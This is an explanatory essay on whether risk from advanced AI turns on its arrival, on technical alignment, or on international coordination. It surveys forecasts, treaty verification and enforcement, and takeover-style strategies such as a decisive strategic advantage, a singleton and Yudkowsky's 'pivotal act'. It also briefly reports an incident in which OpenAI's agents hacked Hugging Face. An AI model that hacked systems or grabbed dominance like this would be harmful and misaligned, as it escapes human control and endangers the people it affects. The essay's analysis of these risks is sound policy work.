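# Does the risk from advanced AI depend on whether the technology arrives or on whether the world can coordinate over it?

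## What are the two claims, and where do they differ?

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, such as research, programming and planning. Developers in several countries are trying to build it, and the leading efforts are in the United States and China. Many researchers, and some of the executives who run these efforts, expect large benefits from it but also fear a catastrophe, even human extinction. They disagree about what will determine the outcome.

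On one view, the main open questions are technical: whether anyone will build advanced AI, and whether it will do what its makers intend. On the opposing view, the danger would remain even if one developer succeeded at both, because another company or state could build a similar system less carefully. The blogger dynomight tells this as a short story in *The second system problem*. A careful person solves the very hard problem of making an AI that would never hurt anyone, and builds a harmless one. A careless admirer then builds his own without solving the problem, and everyone dies.

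### The basic terms

Many writers use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean roughly the same thing as advanced AI, though some define it more strictly than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, an essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing, defines it less strictly, as an AI that is as good as most experts at most of the intellectual tasks a person can do on a computer. This definition doesn't require the AI to do physical work or most whole jobs.

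Superintelligence means something further off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes it as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. News reports can use the term more loosely. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, so the accord in its headline concerns the components, ports and power supplies behind all kinds of AI.

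Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend rather than aims of its own. It is a problem because developers do not write a modern system's behaviour line by line. An automated training process sets billions of numbers inside the system, and, as Scher and colleagues point out, nobody can adjust those numbers by hand to give it a particular goal. Bengio and colleagues define alignment more broadly, by human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of the developer, the user or society as a whole. Under the narrower definition, an aligned system will help its makers do harm if that is what they want.

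Deployment means putting a system to use, inside or outside the developer's organisation. Bengio and colleagues use the word for making a system available to users. A company that uses a new model for its own research but doesn't sell it has deployed it in the wider sense, and a rule that applied only on public release would not cover it.

In this debate, coordination means that parties who could each go ahead alone accept common limits on what they do. It can range from a loose understanding between two companies to a treaty with inspectors. The case for it starts from competition. A developer who makes a system safe gives up some time, money or performance, a loss that much of the literature calls the alignment tax. A rival who gives up less may get ahead, which gives the careful developer a reason to cut back on safety too. Bengio and colleagues call the result a "race to the bottom",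 in which developers progressively cut precautions.

An agreement to stop such a race needs verification, which Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, define as "checking that all parties follow agreed-on rules". They argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, since one-sided restraint could leave them at a disadvantage. Even if inspectors established that a country trained no model with more than a certain amount of computing, it would remain an open question whether that limit keeps dangerous systems from being built. Engineers also use the word in a different sense. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), verification means assessing whether a system works as specified, so a model could pass that test in a country that was breaking its treaty obligations.

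Enforcement means preventing or penalising breaches through law, sanctions, control of supplies or force. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers verification and leaves out enforcement as a different aspect of an agreement. Inspectors who discover a hidden data centre have verified a breach, but someone else still has to shut it down. Some tools could both verify and enforce, and for those Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that no single party can turn the inspection system against the others.

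### Three claims

The technical view combines two claims, because "achieving the technology" can mean either building advanced AI at all or building a version that does what its makers intend.

The arrival claim is that the risk depends mainly on whether and when someone builds advanced AI, safe or not. If nobody builds it, the dangers peculiar to it never appear. If it comes in forty years rather than next year, institutions and safety methods have time to mature. Both pessimists and optimists about alignment can hold this claim. A pessimist might think advanced AI would be dangerous in anyone's hands, so the risk depends on whether it comes. An optimist might think societies adapt to new technologies when they have time, so the risk depends on how much time they get.

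The technical-success claim is that the risk is largely settled once a leading developer can build aligned advanced AI. Taken alone, this passes over everybody else who might build it, and its holders need a reason why the others stop mattering. They have several to choose from:

- The leader might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on everyone else, and use it to stop unsafe projects.
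- Its aligned systems might protect the world against unaligned ones that come later, the idea that dynomight calls a guardian.
- The safety cost might turn out so small that rivals adopt the safe method without anyone making them.

The first two reasons depend heavily on catch-up time, or how long rivals take to match what the leading developer can do. A guardian with a ten-year lead is in a different position from one with a six-month lead.

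The coordination claim is that no deployment can be assured safe unless common limits bind everyone who can build advanced AI. On this view, an uncoordinated world might come through by luck, or because every developer happened to be careful, but nobody could know this beforehand. The group that the limits must bind can also grow. BlueDot's *Global vulnerability* argues that soon after one party becomes able to deploy unsafe AI, many others may be able to as well, since recent advances have spread quickly across borders and weak information security could spread them faster. Scher and colleagues therefore insist that a halt "must extend to all countries". They estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused without worldwide enforcement, the pause would last until the next closest developer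 caught up, likely in a couple of years.

In response to the arrival claim, advocates of coordination argue that knowing advanced AI will arrive is not enough to predict how it will go, since the same technology could come into a world with common limits or one without them. They also dispute the technical-success claim, arguing that one safe system does nothing by itself to remove the unsafe ones. Most of them do not dismiss alignment. *Alignment is not enough* calls it "necessary, but not enough for AI to go well".

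The claims lead to different institutions, partly because their holders treat different things as settled.

| Claim | What its holders take as given | What they treat as uncertain | Institutions they call for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrival claim | The gravest dangers come only with advanced AI | Whether anyone will build it, and when | Bodies that track and forecast what AI can do; tests of new systems; plans that take effect once systems reach a set level |
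| Technical-success claim | Someone will build advanced AI, and a leader with a safe version can keep others from undoing the result | Whether that leader can align it in time | Well-funded safety research; tight security at the leading developers; domestic regulation; export controls on chips to protect the lead |
| Coordination claim | Several parties will be able to build advanced AI, and some will take less care than others | Whether states and companies will accept common limits and keep to them | An agreement that covers every capable state; a body to verify it; sanctions, control of supplies and, at the extreme, force |

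The rows overlap in practice. Governments can test systems and fund safety research under any of the three claims, and export controls can serve a single country's lead or a worldwide agreement. But the technical-success row can work without an international agreement, at least for a time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is about verification between states, but it accepts that cooperation may be unnecessary if chip controls and very strong cybersecurity preserve the American lead. The federal government could then control frontier development through domestic law without worrying, in the short term, that it would happen elsewhere.

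### What it means for the risk to "turn on" something

People who say that the risk depends on alignment, or on a treaty, can mean different things. Some mean that it is the largest uncertainty, so learning how it will turn out would change their estimate of the risk more than learning anything else. Others mean that safety fails without it, however well everything else goes. A funder or a minister is more likely to mean that effort spent on it changes the outcome most.

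Suppose the residents of a block of twelve flats are worried about a gas explosion, and the city may or may not run a gas main to the building next year. They are most uncertain about the city's decision, which they put at even odds, and without gas there can be no gas explosion. If the gas does come, safety requires a way to connect a stove without leaks, and without one, no house rules about who fits the stoves would help. But fitters have known how to do this for generations, so the residents have no doubt about it and would waste their money inventing a better joint. They can, however, change the behaviour of the household on the fourth floor, which plans to save the fitter's fee by doing the job itself. Spending an evening getting all twelve households to hire a qualified fitter and let the caretaker check the work would lower the danger more than anything else the residents could do.

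So the question the residents are asking determines whether the risk depends on the city's decision, a sound joint or an agreement among neighbours. The answers also depend on the facts. If the city has already dug the trench, the gas is almost certain to arrive. If nobody knows how to make a joint that holds, an agreement to hire a qualified fitter would not help, but an agreement to stay with electric stoves would still keep the building safe. The example does not show which of these situations advanced AI resembles.

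The two claims differ in logic, because only one thing can be the largest uncertainty, while safety can have any number of necessary conditions. In the gas example, once the gas is on, the residents need both a sound joint and the fourth floor to use it. But a condition isn't necessary if safety can be achieved without it. Some people argue that a world able to stop everyone from building advanced AI could do without alignment, and that a complete technical solution would leave little need for coordination. If each were enough on its own, neither would be strictly necessary.

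Writers on AI use all of these meanings, often without saying which. Bengio and colleagues describe a large unknown: they call the overall trajectory of AI "deeply uncertain", with progress by 2030 anywhere from a plateau to a dramatic acceleration. That fits the arrival claim in its first meaning, though they do not say that the risk depends mainly on it. *Alignment is not enough* describes a necessary condition. *Want to win the AGI race?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is about where to put effort. It suggests that the ability to align a system could become "the binding constraint" on deploying it, and concludes that even a developer who cares only about winning should invest far more in alignment.

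Some of the apparent disagreement goes away because the date of arrival could be the largest unknown even if common limits are necessary for safety. The technical-success claim and the coordination claim do conflict, over whether safety can still fail because other developers face no limits once a leading developer has an aligned system. The arrival claim and the coordination claim differ mainly over which unknown affects the risk more, and the answer depends on the probabilities used. Resolving either dispute would not show where the next year of work would do the most good, since nobody may be able to influence a large uncertainty.

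### What "afterward" takes for granted

Some advocates of coordination want the world to agree on what to do about advanced AI before anyone builds it. Scher and colleagues want to halt the advance of AI before anyone creates AGI that could automate AI research, and to keep the halt in place for as long as the alignment problem takes, potentially decades. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* sets out a statement against developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement doesn't cover AI that merely matches people, so a signatory could accept advanced AI and still want limits on what comes next. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that in November 2026 US Representative Yassamin Ansari called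 for both a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and said that this "can't wait until 2027". In the same report, President Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

If limits of this kind took hold, whether advanced AI arrives at all would depend partly on coordination, so the two uncertainties could not be treated separately. The two sides of the dispute over when to regulate also disagree about how much regulators can know early and how much they can still control later.

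"Afterward" also assumes an arrival date, and there is no agreed one. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that the meaning of AGI "has slipped" since the term was confined to technical papers. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither man had given a definition or a test. A month later Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said AGI was two to three years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). One Useful Thing's verdict on whether Claude Fable 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, counted as AGI was "almost".

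The same thing has happened with the stronger term, "superintelligence." In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that he had worked out with the company's model Claude. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reported that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied by asking why such a technology still could not master driving, which most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours. Two people could agree that limits should wait until advanced AI arrives and still disagree about whether it has arrived.

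## Does the risk depend mainly on whether advanced AI arrives?

The argument for the arrival claim is short:

1. The dangers peculiar to advanced AI cannot occur unless somebody builds it.
2. Nobody knows whether anybody will, or when.
3. So the world should find that out first, and costly enforcement before then, such as caps on computing or inspectors in data centres, is premature.

The first line is close to true by definition, and the second depends on evidence. The third contains two conclusions, one about what to find out and one about what to do in the meantime. Someone can doubt that advanced AI is near and still reject both conclusions.

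### Who makes this argument?

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave the best-known version. In a February 2015 interview in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he compared work on evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars. Either could become a pressing problem in hundreds of years, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". A year later, Fortune (2016) reported that he told a conference, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." He didn't object to committees on the subject, but he didn't want to sit on one. Ng was forecasting that the danger is centuries away and also claiming that nobody this early knows what work would help. The second claim could be true even if the danger is closer than he thought.

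Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) advised policymakers to spend most of their effort on more urgent harms, arguing that superintelligent AI was a remote prospect and that there was "still plenty of time". It accepted that such AI could be extremely dangerous and that nobody had solved alignment.

Yann LeCun, who shared computer science's highest prize for work that underlies today's AI, is the most prominent person making the case in 2026. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reported on a lecture he gave in Paris that September. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly by predicting the next word in a text, and LeCun said they were not a viable path to human-like intelligence. He thinks AI smarter than people will probably emerge one day, though not within three years, and that only such AI could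 bring the dangers others warn of. Until then, he would regulate uses of AI, in medicine or transport for example, under those fields' existing rules.

Two weeks later LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he had "zero concerns" about the year's incidents with runaway AI agents, such as the July hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's agents. He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" test environments and called such incidents "totally preventable". According to De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, he worries less about extinction than about regulatory capture, in which dominant companies shape the rules to keep smaller rivals out.

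LeCun has a financial stake in this. Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) reported that his company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round. The company is developing "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves, and LeCun hopes they might lead "perhaps all the way to human intelligence". If they do, his first premise gives people a reason to worry about AMI Labs. Alliancy made the same point at the end of its report.

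Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, shares much of the doubt but not the conclusion. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) told readers not to fear extinction by 2030. He wrote that it is not yet true that machines are superintelligent, but that it is "presumably true eventually". On the podcast Keen On America, he said he expected AGI by 2100 but perhaps not by 2050, and still called for regulation now. He also wants regulation because AI already does harm and power is concentrating in a few companies. Neither of these reasons depends on advanced AI arriving, so the first premise doesn't affect them.

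### What do the forecasts show?

The second premise treats arrival as an open question. The largest recent survey suggests that "whether" is less open than "when".

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that a standing panel made between 20 April and 11 May. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers, as well as "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, but expect it in 2047.

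Multiplying the answers gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. This is rough, since the medians come from separate questions and their product may not match any one expert's view. The result still differs greatly from Ng's hundreds of years, but the timing is very uncertain, with 26 years between the early and late quartiles.

Other forecasters expect it much sooner. In July 2026, users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, predicted that "weakly general AI" would arrive in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032.

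Some forecasts start from measurements of what AI can do now. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey, the record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. Eighteen days later, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert had expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The median expert expected models to reach eight hours in 2030, while the median superforecaster expected it in 2028.

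These figures describe software tasks, and a lawyer's or a manager's work might not follow the same curve. A model with an 80% success rate still fails one time in five, which is too often for many jobs. METR is also running out of hard enough tasks. It considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current set, and the Mythos preview had already reached 16 hours on the easier measure, which requires only a 50% success rate.

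The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, originally built its forecasting model on METR's numbers. The model predicts the date of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026 the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier. A forecast based on METR's numbers inherits METR's difficulty with long tasks, although the group says its evidence has since improved.

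AI has made visible progress since those forecasts. In late November 2026, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* still described the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis as unverified. Within days, Zvi treated it as settled in *AI #196*, an issue of his weekly newsletter. He reported that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

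All this has made the Brookings essay outdated. In July 2025, it cited a disappointing new OpenAI model and said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary technician. Much of AI research is writing software, and by May 2026 a model could usually finish software tasks that take a skilled person three hours.

But sceptics have a fair point that producing a mathematical proof does not demonstrate general intelligence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that people confuse success on particular tasks, including open mathematical problems, with general intelligence. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive but suspected that it would do best where answers are easy to check, and expected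 plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. His view gets some support from *AI #197*, in which Zvi found the later GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways.

### Why do the forecasts differ so much?

Part of the gap comes from definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a strict definition that requires a system on the market to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A single occupation in which AI falls short could delay the date by years. At the other extreme, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who thinks that AGI has arrived, called it a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) concluded that the term had become marketing.

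The strict definition of AGI may be the wrong one for judging the danger. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio argues that AI doesn't need every human ability to become dangerous. Matching the best human AI researchers would be enough, because a company could then run hundreds of thousands of copies and speed up its own progress enormously. The panel wouldn't count such a system as AGI if it cost six times as much as human researchers. Someone who accepts the first premise and waits for the panel's AGI could therefore wait too long.

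Experts also disagree about which methods will lead to advanced AI. People who extend METR's curve assume that the methods behind it will keep working, while LeCun thinks they won't. Many researchers shared his doubts. Brookings cites a survey of 475 researchers, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, in which 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. But the question was only about scaling up, and developers can also add new methods. Marcus had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs "symbolic world models", meaning explicit representations of how things in the world relate, and he was delighted to find GPT-6 Astra building them. A researcher could therefore have been right in 2025 that scaling was not enough and still have been badly wrong about when general intelligence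 would arrive.

Agreement on definitions would not close the gap, because individual experts are unsure too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), an earlier paper on the same panel, attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. More measurement may not help much either, because people who accept the same measurements disagree significantly about what they imply. That disagreement led METR (2025) to run a small pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, asking 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what would follow from various hypothetical results on AI's ability to do AI research.

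The forecasts also change. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracked individual forecasters and found that nearly all who changed their dates in 2025 moved them later, while everyone who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, the best known of the *AI 2027* authors, moved his later and then earlier. Between those changes, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Kokotajlo had come round to Marcus's view that AGI would probably not arrive this decade. A government that tied its policy to the current forecast would have relaxed in 2025 and hurried in 2026.

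Neither side's record should settle the matter. In 2024 a Romanian news report, *Un pionier al Inteligenței Artificiale*, said that LeCun wanted to see the beginnings of a design smarter than a house cat before anyone worried about controlling superhuman AI. It also reported Elon Musk's statement that AGI might come by 2026. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accuses the psychologist Steven Pinker of dismissing further progress as implausible with each new generation of OpenAI's models since 2019. On the other side, if an event that people warned about has not happened yet, that is only weak evidence against it. *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* gives the hypothetical example of someone in 1911 mocking a 1906 warning about a great-power war.

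### Does uncertainty justify waiting?

Preparation for advanced AI can't necessarily wait, even if the sceptics are right that the technology is probably decades away. Bengio's main reply to people who expect AGI only in many decades is that nobody knows when it will come, while laws, regulators and treaties take "many years, if not decades" to set up.

Take an international body that inspects data centres, and assume that it needs eight years from the decision to create it to its first reliable inspection. The forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute panel then give a rough chance that AGI comes before the inspectors are ready:

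| Governments decide in | Inspectors are ready in | Chance that AGI comes first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2031 | 2039 | about 20% |
| 2042 | 2050 | about 40% |
| 2057 | 2065 | about 60% |

Governments could instead wait for a clear warning. This works only if the warning comes at least eight years before advanced AI arrives, because inspectors would take that long to be ready. Waiting therefore requires confidence that the signs will appear early enough and that governments will recognise them, as well as a low probability of arrival. The dispute over whether AGI is already here gives little reason for confidence that governments would recognise the signs.

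Whether an early start is worth the money depends on how much it lowers the chance that AGI arrives before the inspectors. Suppose a decision in 2027 instead of 2031 costs an extra $10 billion and lowers that chance from 20% to 12%, and that having no inspectors when AGI arrives adds five percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. The early start then lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.08 × 0.05, or 0.4 percentage points. That is worth $10 billion if a catastrophe would cost more than $2.5 trillion, which is only a few per cent of what the world produces in a year. Somebody closer to Ng's view might think that the early start lowers the chance of being late by only a tenth of a percentage point, in which case the catastrophe would have to cost more than $200 trillion. Anyone who takes human extinction seriously as an outcome would probably still pay, but the case is no longer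 easy.

All of these inputs except the panel's forecasts are invented, and defenders of waiting can challenge several of them. The weakest is the assumption that the inspectors would be useful. Marcus said on Keen On America that probably nobody has yet invented the technology that will lead to AGI. If so, inspectors who had spent eight years learning to count the chips in an LLM's data centre might be looking at the wrong thing. The cost could also exceed the budget if LeCun is right that big companies would use the rules against small ones. The calculation also leaves out how fast AI would change the world after it arrived. If the change were slow, as people who see AI as a "normal technology" expect, late inspectors could still catch up.

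These objections are strongest against expensive, specific measures. A permanent cap on computing could do a lot of damage if the danger turned out to be far off or to come from a different kind of system. Training inspectors, giving a regulator legal powers and agreeing with other states on what to measure would cost much less, and most of that work would still be useful if the technology changed. So the sceptics' argument can support delaying costly enforcement, at least for people who accept their timelines, but it doesn't support delaying this preparation.

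### Could people decide not to build it?

Advanced AI would arrive only if people built it, at great expense, and they could decide not to. Forecasts of its arrival can make it sound like an event outside human control, such as an earthquake.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a reason to doubt that a decision not to build advanced AI would last. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he proposed the technological completion conjecture, which is roughly that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. On this view, if one company declines to build something, another company, country or generation will build it.

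The conjecture is weaker than it sounds. It applies only if development continues, and it gives no date. A world that delayed advanced AI for two hundred years and then built it would still fit the conjecture, but the delay would have mattered greatly to everyone alive during it.

Matthijs Maas, in *Paths Untaken* (2022), argues that history contains a surprising number of candidate cases in which people delayed or abandoned a technology even though it seemed to promise profit or strategic advantage. Katja Grace, in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), gives her own list of such cases and objects to the habit of treating restraint as impossible. These cases are easy to overlook because a technology that nobody built leaves little evidence.

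One of Grace's cases is recombinant DNA, the splicing of genetic material from different organisms. In the 1970s biologists paused some of their own experiments, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar, California, to write safety guidelines. Research then went ahead under those guidelines. Bostrom could accept this case without changing his mind, because the scientists delayed the technology and made it safer but did not give it up.

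Human cloning is a harder case for his argument. After researchers cloned Dolly the sheep in the 1990s, many countries banned the cloning of people, and a strong norm against it has held without a complete global treaty. Grace points out that countries have largely refrained from pursuing human reproductive technology without any explicit agreement, although it might have made them more competitive. This also bears on the coordination claim, because it suggests that a shared aversion can sometimes replace a treaty.

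Neither case involved incentives as strong as those to build advanced AI. A cloned child takes about twenty years to grow up, so a state that broke the norm would gain little for a generation, and most people find the idea repugnant. AI already makes money, and armies want it. The cases show that people don't always build whatever they can, but they are poor evidence that restraint would hold against incentives this strong. Arms-control treaties are a closer match in incentives, but they raise separate problems with checking compliance.

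Some people inside the industry have also begun to question whether superintelligence is inevitable. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, announced that "superintelligence is arriving". In the same post, according to Common Dreams, he urged the industry to rethink the assumption that it is inevitable and that the only question is how to develop it safely. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, which is sceptical of the claims about extinction, also objects to presenting technical advance as close to "an inevitable law of nature".

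If restraint can work at all, a forecast of whether AGI will arrive is partly a forecast of what governments and companies will choose. Suppose two forecasters both give an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. The first is sure that nobody will try to stop it, but sees a 20% chance that the engineering will fail. The second is sure that the engineering will succeed, but sees a 20% chance that governments will prevent AGI until at least 2100. The survey would record the same answer for both, even though the first would learn most from following the laboratories and the second from following the negotiations.

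This is a problem for the arrival claim, which was supposed to let people settle a technical question before they took on the political one. The second forecaster has no technical question left to settle. Restraint would also have to extend beyond one country to delay arrival much, since Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months.

### What institutions would this view need?

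Anyone who thinks the risk depends entirely on whether advanced AI arrives should want advance warning of it. That calls for regularly measuring what the best systems can do, requiring companies to report the results even for models they use only internally, and writing rules that take effect only when a system reaches a stated level of capability.

Companies have started doing some of the measurement themselves. Zvi reported that in late 2026 OpenAI published figures for how its models' perplexity had improved during the first stage of training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI asked other companies to publish their figures and suggested using them to pace development. According to Zvi, it has also agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who examine AI systems from inside the company. These steps are voluntary, so a company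 can stop publishing a figure when it becomes embarrassing. A law that required reporting would remove that option, at least in the countries that passed one.

The thresholds are harder to design. A rule has to specify a quantity, and regulators can't tell from a fall in perplexity which new abilities a model has gained. METR's task lengths are easier to interpret, but they can jump. The record task length at 80% success doubled when METR added one model in May 2026, so a regulator who planned to begin work when the record reached two hours would have had no notice.

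The threshold also has to leave enough time for the response. Suppose a law orders the creation of the inspection body, which needs eight years before it can inspect reliably, once a model can complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median superforecaster and median expert forecasts put that milestone between 2028 and 2030, so the first reliable inspection would come between 2036 and 2038. By then, the panel's rough probability that AGI has already arrived is approaching 20%. To get reliable inspections sooner, governments would have to set up the body beforehand and use the threshold only to activate its powers.

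## If one developer can build advanced AI safely, is coordination still needed?

Suppose a company has built advanced AI safely. The AI pursues what its makers intend, outside testers have looked for hidden aims and found none, and the engineers know how to repeat the result with the next model. In dynomight's story, the trouble starts here, because the careless admirer is still building his own system. Under the technical-success claim, the company has three ways to deal with him.

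The first developer to build advanced AI safely might use it to stop a less careful developer. It might instead leave that developer alone and protect everybody else from whatever the developer builds. Or it might use its AI to help the world work out an agreement that the less careful developer would rather join than defy. If any of these plans works, the world doesn't have to settle the politics of AI before somebody builds it, and the most urgent task is to make sure the first developer gets alignment right.

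### Could the leader stop everyone else?

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom asks whether the first project to build a superintelligent machine could dominate all the others. A project with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one sufficient for "complete world domination", could use it to form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency. The singleton could be a dictator, an all-powerful AI, an elected world government, or a set of effectively enforceable global rules. Any of these could solve the world's major coordination problems. In Bostrom's account, then, coordination is still needed, but the leading project supplies it, and the rest of the world may have no say.

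Whether anyone gets that far ahead depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If this takes decades, employees change jobs, spies steal designs, and several projects advance together. If it takes days, the first project may finish before the second starts. If it takes months or years, one project could pull ahead or several could advance together.

The lead could grow because advanced AI can do AI research. Suppose the leader automates its research six months before its nearest rival and this makes the work ten times as fast. By the time the rival automates, the leader has done five years' worth of research at the old pace. If automation makes research only one and a half times as fast, the leader has done nine months' worth, and the lead has hardly grown. Nobody can know the speedup in advance, so the same head start could mean dominance or very little.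 To stop a rival, the leader must also turn its research into practical means, such as weapons or control of the rival's computers, and building weapons takes factories and materials as well as designs.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about alignment since the early 2000s, argues for something short of world domination. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he says that whoever first has an aligned AI must use it for a "pivotal act", a single large action that prevents anyone else from building an unaligned AI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all the GPUs, the chips that most AI runs on. He doesn't recommend this, and uses it only to give a rough idea of how much power a pivotal act would require. Afterward, the leader could in principle retire and leave the rest of world politics alone, while a singleton would go on governing.

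Yudkowsky thinks that nobody knows how to align a system strong enough to carry out this plan, and that no weaker system would do. If misaligned, an AI that could find and destroy the world's chips would be far more dangerous than one that writes software. So a developer who had aligned an ordinary research assistant would not yet have the aligned system this plan requires.

The leader may also have too little time. It has to test its system, fix the faults, and prepare and carry out an operation to stop every rival before any of them catches up. If it has the six-month lead that Scher and colleagues estimate for the United States over China, and testing and repairs take four months, it has two months left for the operation. A careful leader has less time than a careless one, because safety work uses up part of its lead. The lead can also end in an afternoon if a thief copies the model's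 weights, the billions of numbers set during training.

Rivals would probably not wait to see whether one developer could build advanced AI safely. Suppose a government learns in March that a foreign company will be able to disarm it by September. The company promises to use that power kindly, but once it has the power, nobody could hold it to the promise. The government might reasonably decide to steal the system, sabotage the data centres or attack while it still can. In a 2022 essay on pivotal acts, the AI researcher Andrew Critch made the related argument that a company planning to shut down everyone else's projects by force gives other developers reason to distrust it, which makes a race more likely. Keeping the plan secret would avoid alarming them, but then nobody outside the company could check that the system was aligned.

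A very fast transition would weaken the objection about rivals, since they can't react to something they haven't noticed. It would also leave the leader the least time for testing, so relying on speed to deal with rivals requires alignment to be nearly finished before the transition begins.

A leader might also not use its advantage. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

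The leader in AI might use its advantage for itself, and alignment in the narrow sense would not prevent that. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives the example of a fully automated army of drones. Professional soldiers may object to an unlawful order, but the drones could obey it, and a government could use them to entrench itself. Aligning the drones more closely with their commander would make this problem worse. Amodei would make autonomous weapons subject to courts and legislation as well, perhaps by giving a legal panel an off switch. That might work in a country whose courts still have power over the commander, but under a singleton, the courts would have to restrain the agency that controls everything else.

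### Could a coalition of democracies keep the lead?

Amodei prefers that a group of states hold the lead. In the essay, published in June 2026, he expects that AI could soon amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If such a country had 100 million geniuses, he suggests, its owner could assign ten million to military strategy and ten million to making drones, for example. He compares a nation that faced such a force when its own AI was three years out of date to medieval swordsmen fighting marines from the Second World War.

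Amodei therefore wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and denies them to adversaries. Members would coordinate their safety rules, defend each other against hostile AI, and reject the use of AI for repression at home. Other countries could join if they met these standards, and the coalition would try to make membership increasingly attractive. Ideally, the whole world would eventually join. If it doesn't, he thinks the coalition still puts democracies in the best position to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that stay outside.

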